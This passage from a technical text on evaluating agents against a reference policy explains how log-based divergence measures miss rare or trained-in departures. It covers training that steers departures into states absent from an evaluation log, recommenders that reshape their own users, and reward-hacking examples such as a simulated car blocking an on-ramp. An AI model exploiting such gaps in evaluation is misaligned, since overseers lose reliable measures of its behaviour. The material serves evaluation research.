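A's departures are hard to detect because each has a probability of only 0.001. A departure that the agent makes every time can be just as hard to detect if the reference rarely reaches the state where it happens. Suppose the reference reaches a state once per 100,000 steps, and an agent always takes an action there that the reference never takes, but copies the reference everywhere else. The TV in that state is 1, but it adds only 0.00001 to the average over reference states. An evaluator who accepted any agent with an average of up to 0.001 would accept one with a hundred such states.

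The junction may also be missing from the log altogether. If the log consists of 100,000 independently drawn states, the probability that none of them is the junction is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 = 0.37

More than a third of such logs would therefore give this agent a measured divergence of exactly zero. In ten million steps of deployment, the agent would reach the junction about 100 times. If those steps are split into 10,000 runs of 1,000, and the agent never returns after turning off, about 100 runs end in the unseen region. On average, the agent turns off halfway through the run, so if it gets no reward afterward, the value loss across all 10,000 runs averages only about 5 per run. That may be acceptable if turning off just wastes a journey, but not if it causes a crash.

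A log of about 300,000 independent states would include the junction with 95% probability. Real logs usually consist of consecutive steps, which makes rare states easier to miss. For example, the dangerous state might be a snowstorm that lasts ten steps. If snow still makes up one step in 100,000, a storm begins only once per million steps, and a continuous log of 100,000 steps misses it about 90% of the time. An evaluator who suspects that such states exist can search for them deliberately.

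Language models have the same problem of scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test can therefore miss a rare behavior even if its queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment. To address this, they estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted output, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries to a much larger number. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases they tested. The method relies on some test queries having a raised chance of producing the output, even if they don't produce it. It might give warning of the junction if the agent also had a slightly raised chance of turning off at similar junctions,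 but it would have nothing to extrapolate from if the agent copied the reference perfectly everywhere else.

Sometimes the evaluator does compare the policies at the logged state where the agent leaves the sampled states, but the metric treats a consequential difference as a small one. A robot whose gripper closes a few millimetres from the right place has a tiny squared error and may still drop the cup. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses a misaligned grasp to illustrate how a small error leads to unseen observations. It concludes that success in operation depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets, however low the imitation error. With text, averaging over tokens can make an important difference look small. A coding agent that deletes a folder where the reference would have archived it may differ from the reference at a single token. In a response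 of 500 tokens, even a TV of 1 at that token gives an average of 0.002.

Finally, the agent can reach unsampled states without an exit state if the conditions of the argument fail. Suppose an agent never leaves Road by choice but, like A, would stay in Ditch. On the road described so far, its reference-state TV and value loss are both 0. If deployment adds wind that blows any car into Ditch with probability 0.001 per step, the reference returns at once and loses about 1 over the run, while the agent stays and loses 368. Logs recorded without wind contain no evidence of this, but in logs recorded with wind, the reference would have appeared in Ditch about once per run.

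The change in conditions can be slight. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a two-armed robot that learned to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Its performance dropped drastically after a mild change to its surroundings because it had learned to base its actions on them as well as on the cube. A language model that can distinguish a test from real use poses a similar problem, because its states in deployment contain a cue that the logged states lack.

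### Drift: the car that copies its own braking

Some agents leave the reference's states by accident. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from a human how to stop at a yellow light. The human may consider the timing of the light, any pedestrians and their own previous action. In the recordings, however, the previous action alone predicts the current one almost perfectly, because a driver who is braking now was nearly always braking a moment ago. An imitator may therefore come to rely on the previous action. If it then brakes by mistake, braking becomes the previous action at the next step, so it brakes again. Researchers call this latching, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls it the copycat problem.

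As an extreme case, suppose the driver switches between braking and accelerating once every 100 steps. A policy that repeats the previous action agrees with the driver at 99% of the logged steps, because the log always supplies the driver's own previous action. When the policy runs by itself, it never switches, so if it starts by accelerating, it will go through every red light. Its exit states are the steps at which the driver switches, and an evaluator who scored only those steps would find it wrong every time. But an evaluator would think to do this only if they already suspected copying.

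de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace the failure to a confusion of cause and effect. They imagine a car whose camera can see an indicator on the dashboard that lights up when the driver brakes. An imitator could fit the recordings well by braking whenever the light is on, although the light is a result of braking. Masking the dashboard would then improve the driving by removing information. As evidence from a more realistic setting, they cite results by Wang and colleagues, who trained two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policies had the same architecture, but only one received the car's past positions. In the results below, lower perplexity means better prediction of the expert's actions on held-out data.

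| Policy | Perplexity on expert data | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy that predicted the expert better drove worse on every measure. The size of the difference in collisions is uncertain, because the counts had a spread of 5.72 around the 6.49. De Haan and colleagues also ran their own cleaner tests, changing only one thing. In the Atari game Pong, for example, they printed the previous action on the screen as a small number. The imitator that saw the number had a lower error on held-out expert data than the one that didn't, but it scored fewer points when it played.

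Spencer and colleagues accept that the failure is real but dispute the explanation. In causal inference, a confounder is something that influences both what the policy sees and what the expert does. They concede that a hidden confounder would cause failure however much data there was, but in these experiments the previous state and action are recorded. Ordinary imitation would therefore learn the right rule, given unlimited data from every kind of state and a model flexible enough to represent the expert. They attribute the failure to limited data or an inadequate model, with covariate shift making the consequences worse. They repeated experiments in which imitation had performed badly, including some by de Haan and colleagues, and report reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different models.

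Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues examine that remaining case in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). In their simplest experiment, one of five levers is correct throughout a run. The expert knows which one, but the learner gets only unreliable feedback after each pull. A learner trained on the expert's logs learns to treat past pulls as good evidence of the correct lever, because an expert made the pulls in those logs. When it acts on its own, it pulls a random lever first, treats that choice as if the expert had made it, and keeps pulling the same lever. In one setting it still succeeded only one time in five after 2,000 steps, no better than guessing. Small changes in how often the expert or the feedback was wrong could turn this failure into success. A learner trained on its own runs matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information.

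More recent evidence points to missing states as the main problem, at least in tasks that require memory. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places between runs, which required remembering how many buttons it had already pressed. They then gave it extra training in predicting that number, which should have directed it to the right feature. The robot became better at counting on new expert runs, but on its own runs the accuracy of its count fell from 86% to 18%, and its success at the task fell from 56% to 19%. Near-perfect demonstrations contain few missed presses and corrections, so the robot had learned a way of counting that worked only on histories with few errors.

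The dispute matters most to people who want to repair a policy, because it affects whether they should collect more varied data or find out which features the expert uses. For an evaluator, both accounts mean that agreement on the expert's states can improve while performance gets worse, as happened in the game, in Pong and in the password task.

Newer policies may drift through the opposite of copying, with actions that depend too little on earlier ones. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well each action could be predicted from the one before, both in policies' runs and in the expert's. Older policies, trained by regression, were more predictable than the expert, as the braking story implies. Diffusion policies were some 10 to 100 times less predictable and tended to lose track of their earlier actions,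 even though they received a long history. Copying remains a concern in driving, where *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes Bansal and colleagues' remedy of hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

### Selection: exits that pay

Training for another objective strengthens whichever departures from the reference policy raise the agent's score, as with the agent that went straight to Pit at the first step of a run. The departures that lead to unsampled states are therefore not a random sample of possible errors.

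For small departures from the reference, the agent's gain and its reference-state TV are roughly

Gain per step = Σ w(s) × (chance of leaving at s) × (gain from leaving at s)

TV = Σ w(s) × (chance of leaving at s)

Here w(s) is the share of time the reference spends in state s. Suppose the agent gains 500 points by departing from the reference at 1% of the reference's steps and nothing by departing elsewhere. An agent that departs at random gains an average of 5 points per departure. Training that concentrates the same number of departures at those steps raises the gain to 500 points per departure without changing the reference-state TV. If the departures that earn the most points are harmful, an estimate of harm based on typical errors will be far too low.

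With exact averages, an agent gains no particular advantage by departing from the reference policy in rare states. Each departure adds little to the measured divergence, but the agent also gets few chances to depart. Rare states become more useful to the agent if developers penalise disagreement during training using a finite log, because the log will miss some of them. Suppose there are 1,000 rare states, each of which the reference visits on average once per 100,000 steps. A log of 100,000 independently sampled states will miss about 368 of them, and the agent can depart from the reference there without penalty. If it can tell the states apart, training will push its departures toward the missing ones, even if the agent does not know about the log. An evaluator who reuses the same log will not detect these departures, whereas a fresh log of the same size would include any given one of the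 missing states with probability 0.63.

An agent can also gain by changing which states it will face later. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behavior causes. Their main example is a news recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They call an incentive present if the behavior would improve performance, revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does act on it.

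One of their experiments is a game in which a learner plays each round against its own previous choice. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds a full point, so constant cooperation scores higher over time. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always defect, and ordinary learners did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate raised their own scores in later rounds, so the procedure copied them. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating.

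Another standard method, Q-learning, produced cooperation 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs without any copying of learners. This happened because a learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it credits its current choice with a reward that the previous one earned. In both cases, the objective still covered only the current round.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated the news recommender. Showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers stress that they built these effects into the simulation, so it does not estimate how large they would be in a real service. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the user base faster and users' interests more. The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment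 so that none would benefit from its own influence. This largely restored the intended behavior in the game but did not work for the recommender.

An evaluator could easily mistake this kind of shift for a change in the outside world. If the state recorded in the logs includes each user and the article shown, but not the overall mix of users, every recommendation may look ordinary while the agent changes that mix.

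### Would a competent agent leave?

An imitator that has learned what the reference does often doesn't drift, because its mistakes are too rare to form a feedback loop. Spencer and colleagues trained plain imitators on 25 expert runs for each of several standard control tasks with simulated robots. On the two-legged Walker2d, the imitator scored 5,349 and the expert 5,496. On HalfCheetah, the imitator scored slightly higher than the expert. The weakest result was on the four-legged Ant, where the imitator scored 3,353 against the expert's 4,186, with wide variation between runs. The researchers regard these benchmarks as too easy to reproduce the failures that engineers report from real driving. In these tasks the imitator can represent the expert's policy and observe everything the expert observes, whereas the learner with the five levers can do neither.

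The objection fails for an agent that is competent at something else. In the recommender simulation, population-based training produced more shift than ordinary training among learners with an accuracy above 60%, but less among those below that level. This is a single toy simulation, but the pattern makes sense because a learner has to be fairly good at its task before it can find and use a more roundabout way to score.

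Even an agent that is competent at the reference's task needs exits to do better than the reference. Under the conditions of the exit-state argument, two policies that agree at every state the reference visits earn the same expected reward. A chess program that outplays its teacher must therefore choose its moves differently in some position the teacher also reaches. The teacher's recorded games include that position, but they may include none of the positions that follow the program's move.

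## What does measuring on the agent's own states add, and what does it miss?

Measuring on the agent's own states shows how the agent behaves in the situations its actions lead to. The evaluator runs the agent, compares its policy with the reference policy in each state it reaches, and averages the difference. The reference never takes control, so all the states come from the agent's own run. For Agent A, the sample therefore includes Ditch, which never appears in the reference's logs.

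### A bound without the quadratic growth

Ross and colleagues prove that if an agent disagrees with the reference with probability ε, averaged over the agent's own states, then

Value loss ≤ μ × H × ε

Here H is the number of steps and μ is recoverability, the largest loss in performance that one wrong action can cause if the reference takes over immediately afterwards. Hε is the expected number of disagreements in a run, so the bound assumes that every disagreement causes this maximum loss. The bound follows from the version of the performance difference lemma that averages over the agent's states.

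For Agent A, μ is 1, since each of its disagreements costs one step of reward. Before rounding, the bound is 368.3 and the actual loss is 367.7. The bound is 0.6 too high because it charges for disagreements at the last step, when there is no later reward to lose. (The theorem as published takes μ over every available action, and a car on Road could also turn into Pit. The proof needs only the actions that the agent takes, and A never takes that one.)

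| Agent | Own-state TV | Disagreements per run | μ | Bound | Value loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: leaves rarely, never returns | 0.368 | 368 | 1 | 368 | 368 |
| B: leaves often, returns at once | 0.091 | 91 | 1 | 91 | 91 |
| D: leaves rarely, cannot return | 0.0006 | 0.63 | 999 | 632 | 368 |

Agent D's bound is also correct, but D's low divergence does little to tighten it. Turning into Pit at the first step adds 999 to the loss, and the reference can't undo it, so μ is nearly the whole length of the run. The resulting bound of 632 is no better than the one from whole-run scoring on the reference's logs. An evaluator who saw D's divergence of 0.0006 and assumed that its mistakes added as little loss as A's would predict a loss of 0.6 instead of 368.

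Recoverability depends on the reference as well as the world. Suppose the reference's rule for Ditch were to wait there. The reference never enters Ditch, so its own reward would not change. A's own-state TV would fall from 0.368 to 0.0006 because the two policies would now agree in Ditch, but A would still lose 368. μ would rise to 999 because the reference would no longer drive back.

Ross and colleagues explain that μ stays small if the reference returns, within a few steps of a mistake, to the states it would have been in anyway. If the effect of a mistake halves at each step, the effects add up to at most about twice the initial effect. If the effect shrinks by only a tenth per step, they add up to about ten times the initial effect. In the worst case μ grows in proportion to H, and the bound becomes quadratic again.

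With a good simulator, an evaluator can measure how much loss disagreements cause instead of assuming the worst. The evaluator samples some disagreements and continues the run from each one twice, once with the agent's action and once with the reference's, with the reference policy choosing all later actions. For D, the average difference in outcome would be about 582. Multiplying this by 0.63 disagreements per run gives the true loss of 368.

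### DAgger

Ross and colleagues use the same procedure to train policies. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. That policy then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The new labels join all the earlier data, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
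4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the road world, the first round shows the learner only Road, so it might end up like Agent A. In the second round it drives into Ditch in about 63% of runs, and the expert labels each step there "return", so the next policy can learn to return. Even if that policy still leaves Road once in a thousand steps, it loses only about 1 per run. An agent like D would learn nothing new from the second round, because the expert's label in Pit is "wait", which D already does, and the label on Road is "stay", which was in the original logs.

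In the proof, each round tests the latest policy on the states it visits. Under certain conditions on the loss function, training on all the data so far produces policies that do nearly as well, on average over the rounds, as the best single policy chosen with hindsight. At least one of them must therefore do that well on its own states. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH, one policy has a value loss of at most μHε plus a constant. The term ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, so the guarantee is weak if no available policy can copy the expert across such varied states.

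In one of the experiments, a simple steering program learned to drive in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track from which the kart could fall into space. Ordinary imitation didn't improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. DAgger collected one lap per round, and after 15 rounds its policy no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and its data therefore had no examples of getting free. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert labeled those states with the right actions, and later policies learned from them.

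The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where a program reads a word letter by letter and can use its previous guess as a clue. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The program's guesses made up only a small part of its input, because the letter images were the same whatever it guessed. Measuring on the agent's own states likewise adds most when the agent's actions determine much of what it sees next.

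### The costs of running the agent

Observing D's departure requires letting a car drive into Pit. A simulator avoids this if it reproduces the states that matter. A human supervisor who can take control also offers protection, but changes which states the agent visits.

DAgger has an option that shows how large this effect can be. The expert may take each decision with probability β while the learner takes the rest. Ross and colleagues recommend this for early policies that would otherwise waste time in irrelevant states, and they prove that it shifts the occupancy by a TV of at most βH. Over 1,000 steps, an expert who takes one decision in 10,000 can shift it by at most 0.1, but at one in 1,000 the bound is 1, which is the largest TV possible. If a supervisor took one decision in 100, Agent A's time in Ditch would fall from 37% to about 8%. A supervisor who rescued the car as soon as it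 left Road would reduce A's measured divergence from 0.368 to 0.002. The results of such a test should include the interventions, which are important evidence.

Measuring on the agent's own states can also miss rare departures from the reference policy. A test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of missing a departure that happens in one out of 10,000 runs.

### Asking the reference about unfamiliar states

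The evaluator must also be able to query the reference in the states the agent visits. A stored model can be queried millions of times, but a human expert has to label every state by hand, and a log of past human behavior can't be queried at all. Even a reference that can be queried may not give sensible outputs in states it would never reach. The definition of the road world specifies the reference's behavior in Ditch, but a trained reference would be extrapolating there.

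Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, saw this when training small language models to copy larger ones. At the start of training, the larger model gave the tokens in the smaller model's text an average probability of about 20%, compared with about 90% for its own text. Later, in some runs, the two models' probabilities became very similar on text that had turned largely incoherent. Forward KL equals the cross-entropy between the two models minus the larger model's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. On the incoherent text, both models spread their probabilities almost evenly across the vocabulary, so both terms were close to the largest values the vocabulary allows and nearly cancelled. An evaluator can detect this by reporting the reference policy's entropy alongside the divergence.

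Divergence measured on the agent's own states can also be low when the agent has made a choice that the reference would rarely have made. In another experiment, Piskorz and colleagues instructed the teacher to reason only in Spanish. Students trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly kept answering in English, while the other combinations of text and KL direction nearly always led to Spanish. The researchers suspect that a teacher given the start of an English answer will continue it in English, despite its instructions.

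Suppose the reference opens in English only once in 100 answers, and both models continue identically in whichever language the answer began. If the agent always opens in English, reverse KL is 4.6 at the first token and 0 afterward. As with Agent D, the outcome depends almost entirely on one decision. Averaged over a 100-token answer, reverse KL is only 0.046, although the two models would nearly always answer in different languages.

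Finally, an own-state result applies only to one version of the agent with one set of settings. Suppose developers retrain A so that it never leaves Road but don't change its behavior in Ditch. On the old version's states, the new agent still has a divergence of about 0.368, even though it now loses nothing. A result can also stop applying without any retraining if a language model's temperature (how randomly it samples words) changes. When Piskorz and colleagues tested one partly trained model on 20 questions, its accuracy stayed high up to a temperature of 0.7 and dropped sharply at 1.0. A divergence measured at 1.0 would therefore be based on much worse text than users would see at 0.5.

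### Taking states from both policies

One compromise is to run each policy separately and pool the states, though this still requires running the agent. If each policy's states get half the weight, neither the reference-state nor the own-state divergence can be more than twice the pooled divergence. For Agent A, the even mixture gave a TV of 0.185 earlier, so own-state TV is at most 0.37.

Switching between the policies during a run gives a different mixture. If a coin toss at every step decides which policy acts, A spends only about 0.1% of its time in Ditch, because the reference soon drives back. The average TV is then 0.002, even though each policy makes half the decisions.

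*Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* describes a more systematic way to switch. The algorithm follows one policy until it reaches a state where the two policies' actions differ and lead to different places. It then splits the run, following each policy down its own branch, and can split again at later disagreements. This explores the consequences of a disagreement without waiting for either policy to reach the same place again. The computation grows exponentially with the number of splits, and ten rounds can produce 1,024 branches, so the user sets a limit. A small limit was often enough in practice.

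The method works well for the agent that always turns from the Driveway into Ditch, because one split at the Driveway would show both the normal journey and the failure. But it would miss the failures of Agents A and D, because each branch follows only the policy's most likely action. On Road, both agents' most likely action is to stay, so no branch would reach Ditch or Pit. The paper justifies this shortcut by noting that real policies are often nearly deterministic, but A and D are nearly deterministic too, and all their losses come from the unlikely actions that the branches leave out.

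### Choosing a direction of KL can choose the states

KL divergence can compare two policies' probabilities for whole runs instead of single actions. In that case, the choice between forward and reverse KL also determines which states the measurement uses.

The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. Dividing one policy's probability for the run by the other's cancels the starting state and the environment, which are the same for both. Taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum with one term per step. Forward KL averages this sum over the reference's runs, and reverse KL averages it over the agent's. This gives the chain rule:

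Whole-run forward KL = Σ over steps, averaged over the reference's states, of forward KL at s

Whole-run reverse KL = Σ over steps, averaged over the agent's states, of reverse KL at s

A slightly softened version of the road world, in which no probability is zero, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the reference leaves Road with probability 0.0001 and returns from Ditch with probability 0.999. The agent leaves with probability 0.001 and returns with probability 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, the reference spends an average of 0.1 steps in Ditch and the agent 284. Adding up the KL at each step gives:

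| | Reference's states | Agent's states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 1.4 (whole-run forward KL) | 1,956 |
| Reverse KL | 2.1 | 1,957 (whole-run reverse KL) |

Both directions of KL give the same value in Ditch, 6.9 per visit. Nearly all of the difference between the two whole-run figures comes from how often each policy visits Ditch. The other two entries in the table are valid measurements, but neither is a KL divergence between whole runs.

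In *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) make the same point about training language models. Minimising whole-sequence reverse KL requires training on the student's text, and minimising whole-sequence forward KL requires training on the teacher's. If the objective is defined token by token, a developer can choose the direction of the KL and whose text to train on separately. Piskorz and colleagues add that the chain rule requires a sum over tokens. If each response's sum is divided by the response's length, as in their experiments, the result is no longer proportional to a whole-sequence KL when lengths vary.

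The chain rule also explains why the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning for language models falls on the trained model's own states. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, describe it as a whole-sequence reverse KL. Besides the simple log ratio, many training programs estimate it with

r − 1 − log r, where r = reference's probability / agent's probability

This estimate has the same average when the agent wrote the tokens, is never negative, and is usually less noisy. But it can be much noisier when the policies are far apart. At the fork where the reference turns left half the time and the agent turns left 99% of the time, the estimate is 0.19 for a left turn and 45 for a right turn. The average is still 0.64, but a small sample may contain no right turns.

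In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims, using signals inside the original model as the reward. They then compared the original and trained models on passages making factual claims, matching each direction of KL divergence to its states. They measured forward KL on the original model's text and reverse KL on the trained model's text.

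| States and direction | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model's text, forward KL | 0.0127 | 0.0166 |
| Trained model's text, reverse KL | 0.0151 | 0.0187 |

The divergence per token was 31% higher on unsupported claims in the original model's text and 24% higher in the trained model's. That fits the researchers' aim of changing the model mainly where it was wrong, though they warn that results varied considerably between training runs. The divergence was also higher in the trained model's text, both on unsupported claims and elsewhere, but the table doesn't show whether the text or the direction of KL is responsible. Computing both directions on both sets of text would separate the two effects.

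### Do the agent's own states make better training data?

Piskorz and colleagues varied the source of the training text and the direction of KL separately in distillation. They trained on either the student's own text (on-policy distillation) or the teacher's text (off-policy distillation), and tried each with both directions of KL and two learning rates, which control the size of each training update. The main students had about 1 billion parameters and learned from 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical questions, science questions and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. The researchers ran each combination three times.

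The best average accuracy was 72% when training on the student's text and 73% when training on the teacher's. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% in every combination, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. These results show that a student can learn well from the teacher's states, but they don't show that agreement on those states is a good test of the finished student. The accuracy scores still came from answers the students wrote themselves.

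They then varied the source of the text gradually, from strongly favouring the teacher's choices to strongly favouring the student's. On Countdown, accuracy with forward KL stayed above 80% throughout. Reverse KL was much more sensitive to the source, and at the lower learning rate it did far better on text that favoured the student's choices.

The training updates may explain this. Forward KL changes each token's score in proportion to the difference between the two models' probabilities. At the fork, this gives an update of 0.49 towards turning right. Reverse KL gives only 0.045, because it weights each option by how often the student chooses it. A student trained with reverse KL may therefore learn little from teacher text that contains options it has almost stopped choosing. Reverse KL can also produce extremely large updates when the student favours a token to which the teacher gives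 almost no probability, whereas forward KL's updates to the token scores are bounded.

Among students that had learned Countdown with three numbers, those trained on more of their own text did score 10–15% higher on a harder test with four, whichever direction of KL was used. The advantage didn't reliably last through further reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, after which some students whose scores had started near zero reached the highest scores.

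The teacher's answers on these tasks averaged only 94–135 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to compound. The researchers also tried mathematics problems, where the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens. At the lower learning rate, reverse KL on the student's own text gave the best accuracy. The theory of compounding errors would predict this, but the researchers ran each combination only once and describe the advantage as suggestive.

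## Is it better to compare which states the two policies visit?

Comparing the states that the two policies visit detects Agent D's time in Pit, which barely affected the three action-based measures. The total variation distance between its occupancy and the reference's is 0.368. This kind of measure, called occupancy divergence, shows where an agent ends up, which action differences can miss, but it is harder to estimate. It also gives the same score to an agent that spends that time in a better state instead of Pit.

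### What the comparison adds

The TV between two occupancies is the share of one policy's time that would have to move to other states to match the other policy's. It is 0.368 for A and D, 0.091 for B and 0 for C. Multiplied by 1,000, these figures equal the four value losses. The match is exact only because Road pays 1 and everywhere else pays 0. In general, if each step earns between 0 and 1 depending on the state, moving one step of time changes the reward by at most 1, so

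Value loss ≤ H × occupancy TV

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves the version for discounted rewards. Unlike the bound for own-state divergence, this one doesn't need recoverability, because an occupancy already includes everything that happened after a mistake. It also holds for every reward function in that range, which helps an evaluator who isn't sure of the right reward.

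If the reward also depends on the action, the bound must use state-action occupancy. This doubles B's TV to 0.182, because it counts the steps on which B turns off Road as well as the steps B spends in Ditch.

Occupancy divergence also has a practical advantage over own-state divergence. The evaluator still has to run the agent, but needs only a record of the states the reference visited. Logs of human driving are therefore enough, without working out what the human would have done in Ditch. A's occupancy TV, unlike its own-state TV, also stays at 0.368 whatever the reference's unused rule for Ditch is.

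On the other hand, an occupancy doesn't show where the agent went wrong. D's time in Pit doesn't identify the exit state, and finding it requires comparing actions on Road. Occupancy also measures time rather than harm. A car that hits a pedestrian on one step in 1,000 and otherwise drives like the reference has an occupancy TV of only 0.001. If the collision has a reward of −10,000, the bound has to be multiplied by the range of possible rewards, which is then about 10,000.

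### A bound in one direction

A small difference in actions does put a limit on the difference in occupancy. With a discount factor γ,

Occupancy TV ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × reference-state TV

Both sides of the bound use discounted occupancies. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) states a more general version that also allows the environment to change, and *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves the bound for an imitator and its expert. The reasoning is that a different action can put the agent in a different state from the next step onward. In the worst case, the agent's states differ for the rest of the run, and the discounted weights of those later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ).

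With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 99. Agent A's reference-state TV of 0.001 bounds its occupancy TV at 0.099, and the actual value is 0.090. B's occupancy TV is also 0.090, but its bound is 9.9, which is useless because TV can't exceed 1. *On the Value of Myopic Behavior in Policy Reuse* (2023) gives the bound for any two policies, so we can swap their roles and use the agent's own states. D's discounted own-state TV is 0.00091, so its bound is 99 times that, or 0.090, which exactly equals its occupancy TV.

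Value loss is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the occupancy TV, which is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the action difference, so combining the two bounds gives the same quadratic growth as before. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) find that an imitator's worst-case loss grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), if it is trained to match the expert's actions on the expert's states, but only linearly if it is trained to match the expert's occupancy. The linear bound doesn't make a given agent any safer. A has the same loss whether we describe it by a divergence of 0.001 or 0.368, and the linear bound is better only because the larger number already includes the effect of the horizon. Xu and colleagues caution that their result doesn't make occupancy matching better overall.

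The bound doesn't hold in reverse for state occupancy, because two policies can visit the same states equally often while acting differently at every step. Suppose the reference drives clockwise around a roundabout with four marked points, the agent drives anticlockwise, and each starts at a random point. Both spend a quarter of their time at each point, so their occupancy TV is 0, but their reference-state TV is 1.

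An evaluator can detect the wrong-way driver by including the direction of travel in the state or by using state-action occupancy. State-action occupancy does give a converse bound on reference-state TV, which is at most twice the occupancy TV.

### Testing the two as training penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues compared action and occupancy divergence as ways to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its training reward while doing badly at what its designers wanted. They call the training reward a proxy, and their definition requires it to correlate with the true reward in the states and actions of a base policy, which serves as the reference. Reward hacking then occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

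To prevent it, a developer can subtract a penalty for diverging from the base policy. The usual penalty, as in RLHF, measures how far the two policies' actions diverge in the states the trained agent visits, so the experiments compare this own-state divergence with occupancy divergence.

For their main theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between state-action occupancies:

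χ² = Σ (agent's share of time)² / (reference's share of time) − 1

The χ² divergence puts a much heavier penalty than KL does on time spent in states the reference rarely visits. In the softened road world, where the agent spends far more time in Ditch than the reference does, the KL divergence between the state occupancies is about 2 and the χ² divergence is about 800.

If r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, then

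True gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.4 and χ² is 0.25. The square root is then 0.3, so the true reward rises by at least 0.125 standard deviations. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². An agent can exploit the remainder to raise its proxy score only by changing its occupancy, and χ² limits how much any such change can raise the score.

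They also prove that no penalty on average action differences can give this kind of guarantee in every environment. In one part of their counterexample, the base policy moves permanently from a good state to a bad one with probability 1 − γ per step, where γ is the discount factor. A second policy does so with twice that probability. When γ is 0.999, the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, so the actions hardly differ, but the share of time spent in the bad state in that part of the environment rises from a half to two-thirds. The proxy rewards the bad state, but it agrees with the true reward often enough elsewhere that the two are positively correlated overall. As γ approaches 1, the difference in actions shrinks towards zero, but the difference in occupancy doesn't.

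For any given penalty, the theorem shows that some environment has a horizon long enough to make the penalty fail. In any one environment, a developer could still stop the hacking with a heavier penalty, but that might also stop the agent from improving. The experiments show both hacking and failure to improve.

They used five environments:

- In the traffic simulator, self-driving cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward depends on commute times. An agent can raise the average speed by stopping on the on-ramp forever, so that the cars behind it never slow down the highway.
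- In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In the glucose simulator, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.
- In the chat environment, a small reward model serves as the proxy for a larger one.

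The researchers ran training five times for each combination of penalty type and weight. The table shows the median true reward at the best weight for each penalty, and higher numbers are better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
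| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
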